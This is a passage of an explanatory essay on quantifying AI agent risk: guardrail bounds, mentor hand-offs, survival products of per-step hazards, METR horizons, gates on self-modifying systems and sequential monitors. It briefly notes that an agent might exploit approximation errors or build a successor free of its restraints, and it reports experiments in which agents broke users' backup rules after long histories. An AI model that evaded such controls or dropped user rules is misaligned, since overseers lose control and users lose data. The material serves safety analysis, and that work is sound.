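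Each successful test restore of a backup multiplies the odds of the faulty theory by 0.95/0.999. After 66 successes, the faulty theory's probability is still just above 0.004, so the guardrail uses that theory's figure of 0.05 and blocks the deletion. The 67th success removes the faulty theory from the plausible set, the bound drops to 0.001, and the agent may go ahead with the deletion. One failed restore would raise the odds of the faulty theory fifty-fold, and it would take another 78 successes to offset it.

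A guardrail that averaged over the two theories would start with a harm estimate of 0.0059 and permit the deletion at once. If the faulty theory is true, permitting it exposes the file to a 5% risk. The cautious guardrail has at most a 4% chance of ever wrongly dropping the faulty theory.

The guarantee requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability. Suppose that the new provider's backups are corrupt whenever an archive is larger than a terabyte, and neither theory allows for this. After 67 successful restores of smaller archives, the guardrail permits deleting a large original, which is certain to cause harm. Adding a "large archives" theory with enough prior weight would prevent this. But the indistinguishability argument applies here too. Restoring small archives can never distinguish that theory from the theory that the backups are sound, so the guardrail would keep blocking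 deletions of large originals even if their backups were fine. Restoring a large archive would distinguish the two theories.

The prior must also be large enough for the bound to be useful. In the experiment by Bengio and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a limit. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a guarantee with δ = 0.05 requires α below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent earned little. Larger values let the agent earn more, but the theorem gives no guarantee when α is above 1/1,024. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5.

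For real systems, calculating these probabilities over all theories takes far too much computation, and an approximation may have errors that the agent learns to exploit. The bound also applies to only one action at a time. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would lead to an explosion about 93% of the time.

### Agents with more to lose than to gain

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build caution into the agent's own planning. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. An agent used to good rewards then has little to gain and possibly a lot to lose by trying anything new. Whenever the best expected value it can find falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times so the agent can learn from them.

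The safety theorem applies to any event E that a program can recognise from the agent's history of actions and observations. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest such program. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for some fixed constant C, the agent's planner never causes E before a mentor has caused it.

The proof uses the fact that, for every environment that fits the agent's experience, the prior contains a twin that behaves identically until E first happens and pays −L forever afterwards. Describing the twin takes roughly K(E) more bits, so its weight is at least 2^(−K(E)) times that of the original, up to a constant factor. Until E happens, the two environments predict the same observations, so experience cannot reduce the twin's weight relative to the original's. An action that would cause E for the first time therefore leads to a permanent −L with at least some probability q, and its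 value is at most 1 − (L+1)q. If L+1 is at least 2/q, that value is −1 or lower, and the planner doesn't act when the value is that low.

The proof is correct. For q = 2⁻²⁰, L must be about 2.1 million, and each further halving of q doubles it. The protection weakens as an event becomes familiar. If L is just large enough for the theorem to cover one event, an event that takes ten fewer bits to describe must happen at least 37 times before the planner can cause it.

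For the file agent, the theorem's main weakness is that the event E must be recognisable from the history. Deleting a file whose only backup is corrupt doesn't qualify if nothing the agent has observed reveals the corruption. The theorem does cover deleting a file backed up by the new provider, but a mentor may do that many times without harm and so make it familiar.

The setting is also highly idealised, because the agent's prior covers every environment that a program can, in a certain sense, simulate, and no computer can calculate with such a prior. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, that the mentors must be safe even in situations the agent has created, and that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs.

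They also prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps, while the share of steps that mentors control approaches zero. With their settings and a discount factor of 0.99, mentors still control roughly 73% of steps after 547,500 steps, because a random handover begins about once in 82 steps of the agent's own control and lasts about 220 steps.

### Conformal prediction

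Conformal prediction makes no assumption about how a model works. It turns the model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the company has 999 past backups that someone has checked. For each, it calculates a score that is high when the model rated the true answer unlikely. The 990th smallest score is the threshold. For a new backup, the company keeps each answer, "complete" or "corrupt", whose score is no higher than the threshold. The agent deletes the original only if "complete" is the only answer left.

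If the 1,000 backups are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. It therefore exceeds the threshold with probability at most 10 in 1,000, so the set contains the right answer with probability at least 99%. A bad model makes the sets larger and less useful but does not affect this guarantee.

The 99% is only an average, like the bound from a clean test run. If 1% of backups are corrupt, a procedure that always answers "complete" is right 99% of the time and misses every corrupt one. The company can avoid this by calibrating separately on corrupt backups, but it needs at least 99 of them before it can rule out the answer "corrupt" with an error rate of 1%.

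The guarantee can also fail entirely when the new provider's backups arrive, because they are not exchangeable with the old ones. By the earlier bound, a 1% error rate can rise to as much as 0.01·W + m. For W = 100 this is at least 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Statisticians can correct for a known change by reweighting the old cases, but here nobody knows the change in advance.

### The cost in lost work

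Suppose that the new provider's backups are sound and that 100 of the agent's 500 daily commands rely on them. An operating domain that excludes these backups blocks those 100 commands a day until someone has tested the backups. The cautious Bayesian guardrail requires 67 test restores if they all succeed, and then no further tests or blocked commands. If the available tests cannot distinguish between the theories, the guardrail blocks as many commands as the operating domain does.

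The main drawback of a detector is false alarms. If a system handles about 500 situations a day and one in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90% of the unfamiliar ones but also flags 1% of the familiar ones will give staff about five false alarms a day and one correct alarm about every three weeks. The staff may well start approving requests without checking them.

Asking for help leaves less work undone but takes up the mentor's time. At the 33% rate calculated for five dimensions, the agent would ask 165 times a day, which would take the mentor five and a half hours at two minutes per request. In one dimension, it would ask about 18 times a day, which would take just over half an hour. Plaut concedes that asking may become intractable when too many agents share a supervisor.

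The earlier inequality between risk and usefulness applies to a detector, a Bayesian guardrail or a conformal set at any threshold, because the limit comes from the available evidence. A test restore or a mentor who opens the backup before answering changes that evidence. A mentor who reads only the log that the agent has already read adds much less.

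## How does a small risk per step add up, and what keeps it bounded?

Even with a good detector or a careful mentor, the file agent will occasionally issue a bad command, and it will issue 547,500 commands in three years. Its chance of completing them all without a serious failure depends on the hazard at each command, which is the probability of a serious failure at that command given that none has occurred before.

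### Survival as a product

To survive n steps, the agent must survive the first step, then the second given that it survived the first, and so on. If hₖ is the hazard at step k, the survival probability is

S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) ⋯ (1 − hₙ).

The steps need not be independent, because each hazard is already conditional on success at every earlier step. If the hazard is 0.1% at every step, S(1,000) is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right therefore has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 steps, and about a 50% chance of failing within the first 693.

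The same formula shows how much evidence a long deployment requires. For a 95% chance of surviving a million steps, a constant hazard can be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/1,000,000), or about one in 19.5 million. By the 3/n bound, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58 million tests without a failure. The number of tests is always about 58 times the number of steps, because ln 0.05 is about 58 times ln 0.95. To cover three years of commands, the company would need 32 million tests without a failure. Its 2,000 tests cover 34 commands, which the agent issues in less than two hours.

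### Surviving for ever

In a deployment with no planned end, the agent has a positive chance of surviving for ever only if its hazards have a finite sum. The proof uses the fact that 1 − x is never more than e^(−x):

1. Replace each factor 1 − hₖ in the product by the larger number e^(−hₖ). This shows that S(n) is at most e^(−H), where H is the sum of the first n hazards.
2. If H grows without limit, e^(−H) shrinks to zero, and so does the chance of survival. A positive chance therefore requires a finite sum.
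3. Conversely, suppose that the sum is finite and no single hazard equals 1. Beyond some step K, the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. An agent that reaches step K then has less than an even chance of ever failing afterwards, because the chance of a failure cannot exceed the sum of the hazards.
4. The agent has a positive chance of reaching step K, since that takes only finitely many steps with hazards below 1. Multiplying the two positive chances gives a positive chance of surviving for ever.

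Even if the hazard shrinks towards zero, the probability of surviving every step can be zero. If hₖ = 1/(k+1)², the probability of surviving n steps is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on, which cancels to (n+2)/(2(n+1)) and approaches 1/2. If hₖ = 1/(k+1), it is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which cancels to 1/(n+1) and approaches zero. The probability of surviving 1,000 steps is about 50% in the first case and about 0.1% in the second.

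No company will run its agent for ever, so the theorem by itself rules out very little. An agent with a constant hazard of one in a trillion per command is certain to fail eventually, but its chance of failing within 547,500 commands is about one in 1.8 million. For a finite deployment with total hazard H, the probability of survival lies between 1 − H and e^(−H). If the company keeps H below 0.05, it has at least a 95% chance of avoiding a failure, however the risk is spread across commands.

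### What makes the hazard rise

Assuming a constant hazard can be optimistic, because one mistake may lead to others. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this in 2010 for imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. Suppose the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each step of the expert's own path. After its first departure, it may face situations that the expert never visited and its training did not cover, so every later step may be wrong. A departure at the first of T steps can therefore make all T steps wrong, a departure at the second can make T − 1 wrong, and the expected number of wrong steps can reach about εT²/2. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 5 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to others. Something similar could happen if the file agent misfiled one folder and then chose its next commands based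 on the wrong structure.

The hazard can also rise because an agent loses track of an instruction. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, study conversations in which a user states a safety rule, talks about other things for a long time, and then asks the agent to resume the original task. Nobody attacks the agent or withdraws the rule in these conversations.

Shen and colleagues' mathematical result is a version of the finite-sum theorem. If the hazard is at least ε at every safety-critical opportunity, whatever has happened before, then the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof is correct and follows from the product formula. Here n is the number of moments at which the agent could break the rule, so a hundred messages about Japanese literature do not increase it. Shen and colleagues also point out that a positive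 hazard at every opportunity does not make a violation certain. Hazards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on leave a 29% chance that no violation ever occurs.

The experiments used 103 cases involving files, email, money, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. In one, the user asks the agent to delete a data file but back it up first. In the long version, 84 messages of small talk follow before the user asks the agent to resume. That request either repeats the backup rule or leaves it out. Shen and colleagues ran every case five times with a short and a long history, and with and without the reminder.

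With a long history and no reminder, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs. The rate was 1.0% when it had a reminder, a short history, or both. A stricter measure counts only pairs of runs in which the agent was safe with the reminder and unsafe without it. By that measure, the rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5 and ranged from 6.8% to 27.8% across seven models. Because the runs were matched, it is fairly clear that the combination of a long history and a missing reminder caused the violations. The long histories had only about 6,000 tokens, which is little for an agent that works all day.

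These experiments do not measure how the hazard develops over many opportunities, since each run had one task to resume and there were only two history lengths. If GPT-5.5 had a 12.4% hazard at every opportunity, it would have a 48% chance of a violation within five. But it might break the rule every time in the same 13 or so cases and never in the others. The risk would then not grow for a user who kept asking for one of the safe tasks. Shen and colleagues suggest that a rule gets a smaller share of the model's attention as other text accumulates, but they acknowledge that the way attention works does not alone prove this.

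### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The largest body of data on how agents fail over longer tasks comes from METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems. It gives agents tasks for which it has measured or estimated how long people take. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. The 50% horizon is then like a radioactive half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

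METR's data can be used to test this model. If success falls exponentially with task length, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model when Ord wrote, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which gives ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizons on METR's old set of tasks were 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09.

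Hamilton (2026) fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the time scale and the hazard is constant if κ = 1, falls over time if κ < 1 and rises if κ > 1. κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and 0.37 for people. These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). But a κ of 0.6 predicts a ratio of 0.15 between the horizons, so Opus 4.5 does not fit this curve well either, and Ord admits to being puzzled by the mismatch.

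The choice of curve makes a large difference for anyone who needs high reliability. Hamilton's curve and METR's log-logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the predicted 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long under Hamilton's curve. As Hamilton says, there is too little data at the extremes to decide between them.

There is a further problem with concluding that the hazard falls during a task. Suppose that every task has a constant hazard, but 40% of tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes for the agent and the other 60% have a half-life of 18 hours. The agent's average success rate is then

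S(t) = 0.4 × 2^(−t/30) + 0.6 × 2^(−t/1,080),

with t in minutes. This falls to 80% at 28 minutes and to 50% at 4 hours 46 minutes, which is almost exactly the record of Opus 4.5. The average hazard drops about fifteen-fold as tasks get longer, because the agent has already failed most of the hard ones and the remaining successes come from the easy group. Ord mentioned this effect in a footnote to his first analysis.

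*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if the curve is log-logistic and the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same curve can arise from tasks whose hazards are constant, falling or rising. Testing more tasks of the same kind cannot determine which. For Opus 4.5, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.09, well below the limit of a quarter.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information. In the two-group example, two attempts at a task lasting 4 hours 46 minutes both succeed 42% of the time, compared with 25% if all tasks of that length were equally hard. A single attempt at a task twice as long also succeeds 42% of the time, because with a constant hazard it carries the same total hazard as the two shorter attempts. If each task's hazard instead follows a Weibull curve with shape k, the single attempt has the same chance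 of success as the two shorter ones when its task is 2^(1/k) times as long. A factor below 2 therefore suggests that the hazard rises within tasks, and a factor above 2 suggests that it falls.

When Zhao applied this to METR's records, no model showed a clearly falling hazard. For each of the five strongest models in the older data, the 95% intervals indicated a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only attempts launched at different times, which are less likely to share a technical fault. In the newer data, this comparison was possible for five strong models, and the intervals indicated a rising hazard for three. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, they did so for none of ten models.

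The derivation is correct, but the estimates assume that attempts at a task are otherwise independent and that long tasks vary in difficulty as much as short ones. Interpreting the results as a hazard within a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer task. This cannot be tested with METR's data, which do not include the same task at several lengths. Zhao notes that the results would look the same if difficulty grew faster than human working time.

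The company therefore has no good reason to think that its agent becomes safer the longer it works. Even if METR's curves correctly describe how success falls with task length, the company keeps sending new tasks from the same mixture. The share of hard tasks doesn't shrink, so the average hazard per task stays the same.

### Failing a task and doing harm

METR's horizons describe whether an agent finishes its task, not whether it does damage. The file agent fails if it gives up on reorganising a folder, even though every file is still there. It may count as succeeding if it frees up the requested space by deleting the only copy of an archive.

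The GHOST experiments show how much task completion and rule compliance can differ. In the runs with a long history and no reminder, GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of its tasks, and all of its violations occurred in runs it completed. A horizon calculated from these completion data would count every run with a violation as a success and count the failed runs against the agent, even though it broke no rule in them.

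To learn about harm, the company must record the step at which the first violation happens. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this kind of record for a different event, the first step at which an agent makes a claim that ends its episode. It estimates survival with the Kaplan–Meier method, which finds the share of agents still running that get through each step without the event and multiplies these shares together. If 2 of 100 trial agents delete something important at the first step and 1 of the remaining 98 does so at the second, the estimated survival after two steps is 0.98 × 97/98 = 0.97.

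The method also uses runs that end without the event, counting them among the agents at risk until they stop. In that study, every run ended by step 20, so the curve gives no estimate after step 20. A falling hazard in such a curve can also result from differences between agents or tasks, as it can in METR's data.

### Systems that change after testing

So far the agent has kept the same weights throughout. In practice developers update their models, and a self-improving system would propose its own changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change. For the nth change, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts it if it is unsafe, and let TPRₙ (for true positive rate) be the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens wants the gate to meet two conditions:

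- The sum of all the δₙ is finite, so there is a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe change.
- The sum of all the TPRₙ is infinite, so the gate goes on accepting improvements without end.

Scrivens calls a system that meets the first condition almost surely safe. That is too strong, because the hazards 1/(k+1)² have a finite sum but leave a survival chance of one half.

The main theorem concerns gates that judge a change by measured features. Suppose safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features, so no set of readings occurs only with safe changes. To make δ small, the gate must accept only readings that are very rare among unsafe changes. Because of the overlap, these readings are also fairly rare among safe changes. The resulting bound is TPR ≤ C·δ^β, where C and β depend on the overlap and β is below 1. If the gate makes δₙ fall like 1/n^p, with p above 1, and the overlap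 meets a further technical requirement, then the sum of the TPRₙ is also finite and the second condition fails.

The proof is correct for those schedules. Scrivens acknowledges that a gate may meet both conditions if δₙ falls more slowly, for example like 1/(n ln² n), whose sum is still finite. So the theorem rules out a large class of schedules but does not show that gates meeting both conditions are impossible in general. An extension to distributions that change over time claims a finite sum for every finite risk total, but its proof establishes only a bound that grows with the number of changes.

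Scrivens gives an example in which a gate must judge a million changes with a risk budget of 1, meaning that the δₙ add up to at most 1. The best it can do is set each δ to one in a million. If the gate's reading has a bell-shaped distribution for both safe and unsafe changes, with averages one standard deviation apart, it will accept a safe change with a probability of only 0.000087. Over a million changes, these probabilities add up to 87. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a gate that proves each accepted change safe, assuming that such a gate exists and can prove half of the safe changes safe.

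The first figure depends heavily on the assumed separation of one standard deviation:

| Separation in standard deviations | Safe changes accepted, if all million are safe |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | about 2 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 3 | about 40,000 |
| 5 | about 600,000 |

With a separation of 5, the ordinary gate accepts more safe changes than the one that relies on proof. If the overlap comes from measurement noise, a developer can raise the separation from 1 to 5 by averaging 25 independent measurements. Averaging will not help if the overlap arises because the tests don't measure some important difference. Scrivens reports separations of 0.06 to 0.09 in three physical control systems, but these may not be a good guide to updates of language models.

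The risk budget also doesn't account for how often unsafe changes come up. A budget of 1 would allow one accepted unsafe change on average if all million proposals were unsafe. If only one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, the gate can set δ to 0.001 and still accept one unsafe change on average. With a separation of 1, it then accepts about 18,000 safe changes. But an average of one is a very loose limit if a single unsafe change could be disastrous. If every proposal may be unsafe, lowering the budget to 0.05 reduces the number of safe changes accepted at the same separation from 87 to about 8.

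Scrivens proposes an escape that starts from a version of the system already proved safe with some margin m. If the system's behaviour changes by at most L for each unit of change in its weights, then every version within a distance of m/L is also safe. The gate accepts only versions within that distance, so it never accepts an unsafe change, provided that m and L are correct.

The ball check is also a yes-or-no rule based on one feature, the distance from the starting point. The theorem doesn't apply to it because no unsafe version lies inside the ball, so the assumption about overlap is false for that feature. The difference comes from the information available to the gate, in this case a proof about the starting version and a valid limit L, although Scrivens presents it as a fundamental difference between classification and verification.

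The ball is also very small for real models. Scrivens calculates that for a language model with 7 billion parameters, only about two steps of fine-tuning fit inside it, even with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. A gate with a fixed ball can accept changes forever, which satisfies the second condition, but every version it accepts stays within about two fine-tuning steps of the original. To go further, someone has to prove a new version safe and draw a new ball around it.

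In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, all 50 modified versions inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of the 100 outside it. Safety meant only that the model had not become too much worse at predicting text. Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions, which may miss the steepest direction in a space of 147,456 dimensions, and multiplied the estimate by five as a precaution. This gave a radius of about 97, but the experiment capped the radius at 2.53, so it did not test the calculated radius.

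Commercial developers currently make far fewer than a million changes, and each is much larger. For 100 changes and a budget of 1, the formula allows an ordinary gate to accept about 9 safe changes, which Scrivens agrees may be adequate for short deployments. The theorem is most relevant to a system that modifies itself continually under a gate whose tests never improve.

### Reducing the number of exposures

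The total hazard is the number of exposures multiplied by the average hazard per exposure, so the company can lower either one. The most direct way to reduce exposures is to take dangerous commands away from the agent. If a wrapper moves deleted files to a recoverable store and only five commands a day can destroy anything permanently, the agent has 5,475 exposures in three years instead of 547,500. Supporting a claim of 95% survival then requires 320,000 clean tests instead of 32 million, if each test covers one such command.

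Under a finite mandate, an agent can act for a fixed number of steps and then must stop. Osogami (2025) argues for regulating advanced agents this way in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*. People can screen out individually harmful actions, but they cannot be certain that a sequence of thousands or millions of actions chosen to achieve a goal is harmless. A limit on consecutive actions is also easy to enforce, because the agent's actions are observable even when the state of its surroundings is not.

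Limiting the length of each mandate keeps the total risk bounded only if somebody really decides, at the end of each one, whether to renew it. Automatic renewal every 1,000 commands leaves the product of the survival factors unchanged. The company could count each mandate without a failure as additional evidence and make the next one slightly longer. But if each mandate is guaranteed only a 95% chance of survival, the guaranteed chance of surviving 14 in a row is below one half.

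With a *risk budget*, the company decides in advance how much total hazard it will accept and stops when it has used that up. A budget can cover an unlimited series of versions if the allowance for each one shrinks fast enough. With a total of 0.05, the company could allow version n a failure probability of 0.05/(n(n+1)) over its whole period of use, since these allowances add up to exactly 0.05. The tenth version would get about 0.00045 and the hundredth about 0.000005. If each test reproduced a version's entire period of use, showing at 95% confidence that a version is within its allowance would take about 6,600 clean tests for the tenth version and 600,000 for the hundredth. The confidence levels need a budget too, because if 100 versions each slightly exceeded their allowance, testing at 95% confidence would wrongly approve five of them on average.

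Monitoring reduces exposures by stopping the agent when its behaviour gets worse. The company will want to check the record every day, but an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate almost certainly raises a false alarm sooner or later if someone keeps repeating it on the growing data. A sequential test avoids this. Suppose that the wrapper logs every forbidden deletion the agent attempts, and that the company tolerates one attempt per 10,000 commands but wants to know if the rate reaches one per 1,000. The monitor works as follows:

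1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each attempt, multiply the score by 10, the ratio of the two rates.
3. After each command without an attempt, multiply it by 0.999/0.9999.
4. Stop the agent if the score reaches 20.

As long as the rate is no higher than the company tolerates, the expected score never rises from one command to the next. The inequality behind the cautious Bayesian guardrail then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to 5%, no matter how often anyone checks it. Two attempts within about the first 1,800 commands are enough to stop the agent.

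This monitor reacts slowly after a long clean period because every clean command lowers the score. After 90 clean days, the score would reach 20 only after 19 attempts in quick succession. The company can correct this by starting a new score every day, weighting the score from day d by 1/(d(d+1)), and watching the weighted sum. Five attempts are then enough to reach 20, and the 5% guarantee still holds because the weights add up to 1. The method requires a log that misses no attempts, and it helps only if attempts tend to come before the failure the company fears.

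### Reducing the hazard

The GHOST results suggest that keeping the agent's history short and repeating the safety rules with each request are easy ways to lower the risk per step. Clearing the history also erases the rules, so the company must supply them again after every reset.

Whether resets help in other respects depends on the disputed shape of the hazard. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that each fresh agent may restart from a high initial failure rate. If the hazard within a run follows a Weibull curve with shape parameter κ, splitting the run into m equal parts multiplies the total hazard by m^(1−κ). With ten parts, the total rises by a factor of 2.5 if κ = 0.6 and falls to a tenth if κ = 2. METR's data do not determine κ within a task, so the company would have to compare split and unsplit runs of its own agent.

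STAR-Guard, a system by Shen and colleagues, uses a language model to extract safety rules from the user's messages and store them. When a related task comes up, it adds those rules to the request. A conventional program then checks each proposed action against the rules and either performs a missing step, such as a backup, or blocks the action. With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 515 runs, and its rate of safe completion rose from 76.3% to 94.0%.

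The 515 runs repeated 103 cases, so if GPT-5.5 tends to act the same way each time a case is repeated, the runs support a bound of only about 3%. Other models still broke rules in up to 7.2% of runs. Every case also involved a required step before a sensitive action, and the program is well suited to checking that kind of rule. The check can fail if the language model misses or misinterprets a rule, but it still lowers the hazard at every command it covers. A second safeguard lowers the hazard further if the two seldom fail together.

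Renewing approval after each change prevents the company from relying on old evidence to approve a new system. It lowers the hazard only if the new tests lead the company to reject or repair bad versions. Small changes need renewal too, given what Bakman and colleagues found about fine-tuning. Frequent updates can easily use up the whole testing budget, because the count of clean tests usually restarts from zero after each one.

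Learning can in principle keep the total hazard finite, but only if the hazard per step falls quickly enough. If the hazard at step k is proportional to 1/k, the total still grows without limit, though slowly. From step 10,000 to step 557,500, hazards of 1/k add up to about 4, which leaves a 2% chance of survival, while hazards of 1/k² add up to about 0.0001. The agent must also learn to avoid serious failures before it has one, whether from a mentor, from attempts that the wrapper blocked, or from mistakes that somebody was able to undo.

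## What goes wrong when damage takes longer to repair than the agent looks ahead?

A system's *recovery time* is how long it takes to return to its earlier state after damage. If recovery time is longer than the agent's decision horizon, as with the archive that staff need two months to rebuild, the agent gives the damage too little weight. Damage also accumulates when recovery takes longer than the interval between damaging actions, even if each action is repairable. A test may also end before the damage shows. These problems can occur separately, so an agent that looks far ahead may still pass a test that was too short to reveal the damage it does.

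### Damage that the agent discounts

Suppose an action brings a gain of 10 now and a loss of 1 at each of the next 50 steps. The total loss is five times the gain. But an agent with discount factor γ multiplies a loss k steps ahead by γᵏ, so it compares the gain with

γ + γ² + … + γ⁵⁰ = γ(1 − γ⁵⁰)/(1 − γ).

The agent accepts the action at γ = 0.9, where this discounted loss is 8.95, but refuses it at γ = 0.99, where the loss is 39.1.

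A longer recovery time would make no difference to the agent with γ = 0.9. As the number of steps grows, the discounted loss approaches γ/(1 − γ), which is 9, so it never exceeds 9 even if the damage is permanent. In general, an agent accepts a permanent loss of 1 per step for any immediate gain above γ/(1 − γ), which is its decision horizon minus one.

An agent may refuse to do the damage even if its horizon is shorter than the recovery time. In this example, a γ of about 0.91, or a horizon of about 11 steps, is enough. The agent with γ = 0.99 has a horizon twice as long as the recovery time, but would still do the damage for a gain of 40. A horizon shorter than the recovery time is therefore a warning sign, but the outcome also depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss.

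Any delay before the losses begin reduces their weight further. At 500 commands a day and γ = 0.99, a loss that begins a day later has 0.7% of its full weight. To give a loss two months away 37% of its full weight, the agent needs a horizon of 30,000 commands, or a γ of about 0.99997. The discount applies to each command, so an upgrade that doubles the agent's speed halves its horizon in days if γ stays the same.

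A language-model agent usually has no explicit discount factor while it works, but other things limit how far ahead its choices account for consequences. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compares the length of a task with four other quantities: how much text the model can take in at once, how long a session lasts, how often the person in charge checks in, and how often some component fails. Suppose an agent deletes an archive that auditors ask for months later, long after the session has ended. Unless someone records the connection between the deletion and the auditors' request, the loss cannot influence what the agent does next time.

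### Damage that recurs before repair is complete

Suppose a system has a capacity of 100, each damaging action removes 10, and staff restore 1 per step, so recovery from one action takes ten steps. If the agent takes such an action every five steps, each cycle removes 10 and restores 5, so capacity falls by 5 per cycle. A ten-step test would end with capacity at 90, which looks harmless. If the agent carries on, the 19th action uses up the remaining capacity at step 90. If it acts every ten steps instead, staff finish each repair just in time for the next action, and this can continue indefinitely.

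In general, damage of size d every τ steps is sustainable if staff can repair at least d in τ steps. Someone who checks the actions one at a time will find nothing wrong, because staff could fully repair the damage from any one of them.

The ability to repair often depends on how much is left, as when staff need catalogues to rebuild an archive or a fish stock needs fish that can breed. The usual model is logistic growth, in which a stock x grows by F(x) = rx(1 − x/K) per step, where K is the capacity and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. Growth is greatest at half the capacity, where it equals rK/4. Pollock, in *Fisheries*, shows that removing a fixed amount larger than this at every step drives the stock to zero, while removing a smaller amount gives two levels at which growth and removal balance. The stock returns to the upper level after a small disturbance, but if it falls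 below the lower one, it keeps falling.

With K = 100 and r = 0.04, growth is at most 1 per step. If steady damage is 0.75 per step, growth equals damage at two levels of capacity, 75 and 25. Capacity stays at 75 if nothing else happens. If an accident takes it below 25, the same steady damage destroys what remains. Pollock calls removal at exactly the maximum rate perilous, because a single season of poor growth is enough to start a collapse.

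Recovery also slows down as the steady damage increases. In this example, a small disturbance shrinks to 37% of its size in 25 steps with no steady damage, in 50 steps with damage of 0.75 per step, and in 125 steps with damage of 0.96. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, calls this critical slowing down, and points out that a system that recovers slowly enough may not withstand another disturbance that comes before it has recovered. Slower recovery could also give the company an early warning, because when steady damage rises from 0.75 to 0.96, recovery time more than doubles while capacity falls only from 75 to 60. Engineers could look for this by timing how long staff take to fix small, harmless faults during a trial.

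### Tests that end before the damage shows

Suppose the agent deletes needed files at a steady rate during a 90-day trial, and that people take 180 days on average to notice a missing file, with the same chance of noticing it each day. By the end of the trial, they will have noticed only 21% of the losses. If they report no losses in 45,000 commands, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 3,200, using the earlier formula 3/(dn) with d = 0.21. If they noticed every loss immediately, the bound would be one in 15,000.

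To make this correction, the company must know how long people take to notice a loss, but it can measure that only for losses someone has noticed. If nobody opens an archive before the annual audit, no one will discover losses there during a 90-day trial that ends before the audit. Running 1,000 copies of the trial at once would not help, because they would all end before the audit too.

Testers can avoid the wait by inspecting the servers. After each test, a program could list every file that had a readable copy before the test and has none now. This works only for kinds of damage that somebody has thought to look for. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that agents on long tasks can drift into unsafe behaviour gradually, which makes the cause hard to trace. It also warns that an agent may take needless risks and still complete its task, so ordinary measures of success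 don't reveal those risks.

Only the short test is strictly a limit on evidence. An agent that discounts damage or acts faster than staff can repair has a design fault, which the company can correct by changing the agent's objective or its permissions. Of the three barriers, this one also has the least AI research, mostly proposals and small simulations. The best-developed theory comes from the economics of fishing.

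### When exhausting a resource is optimal

*Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973) gave the classical result on when a profit-maximising owner will destroy a stock. Suppose one owner controls a fishery, catching fish costs nothing, and the owner discounts future income at a rate δ. The owner can catch a little more now and invest the money, which grows at the rate δ. Fish left in the water increase the stock's future growth at the rate F′(x), the slope of the growth curve at stock size x. At the most profitable stock size, the two rates are equal, so F′(x) = δ. *Optimal management of renewable resources* (Diekert, 2013) derives a more general condition that allows for costs and changing prices.

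For logistic growth, F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K). Setting this equal to δ gives the best stock,

x* = K(1 − δ/r)/2.

An owner who does not discount the future keeps the stock at half its capacity, where the catch is largest. As δ rises, the best stock falls, and it reaches zero when δ equals r. Even the last fish then add value more slowly than money in the bank, so the owner does best by catching them all.

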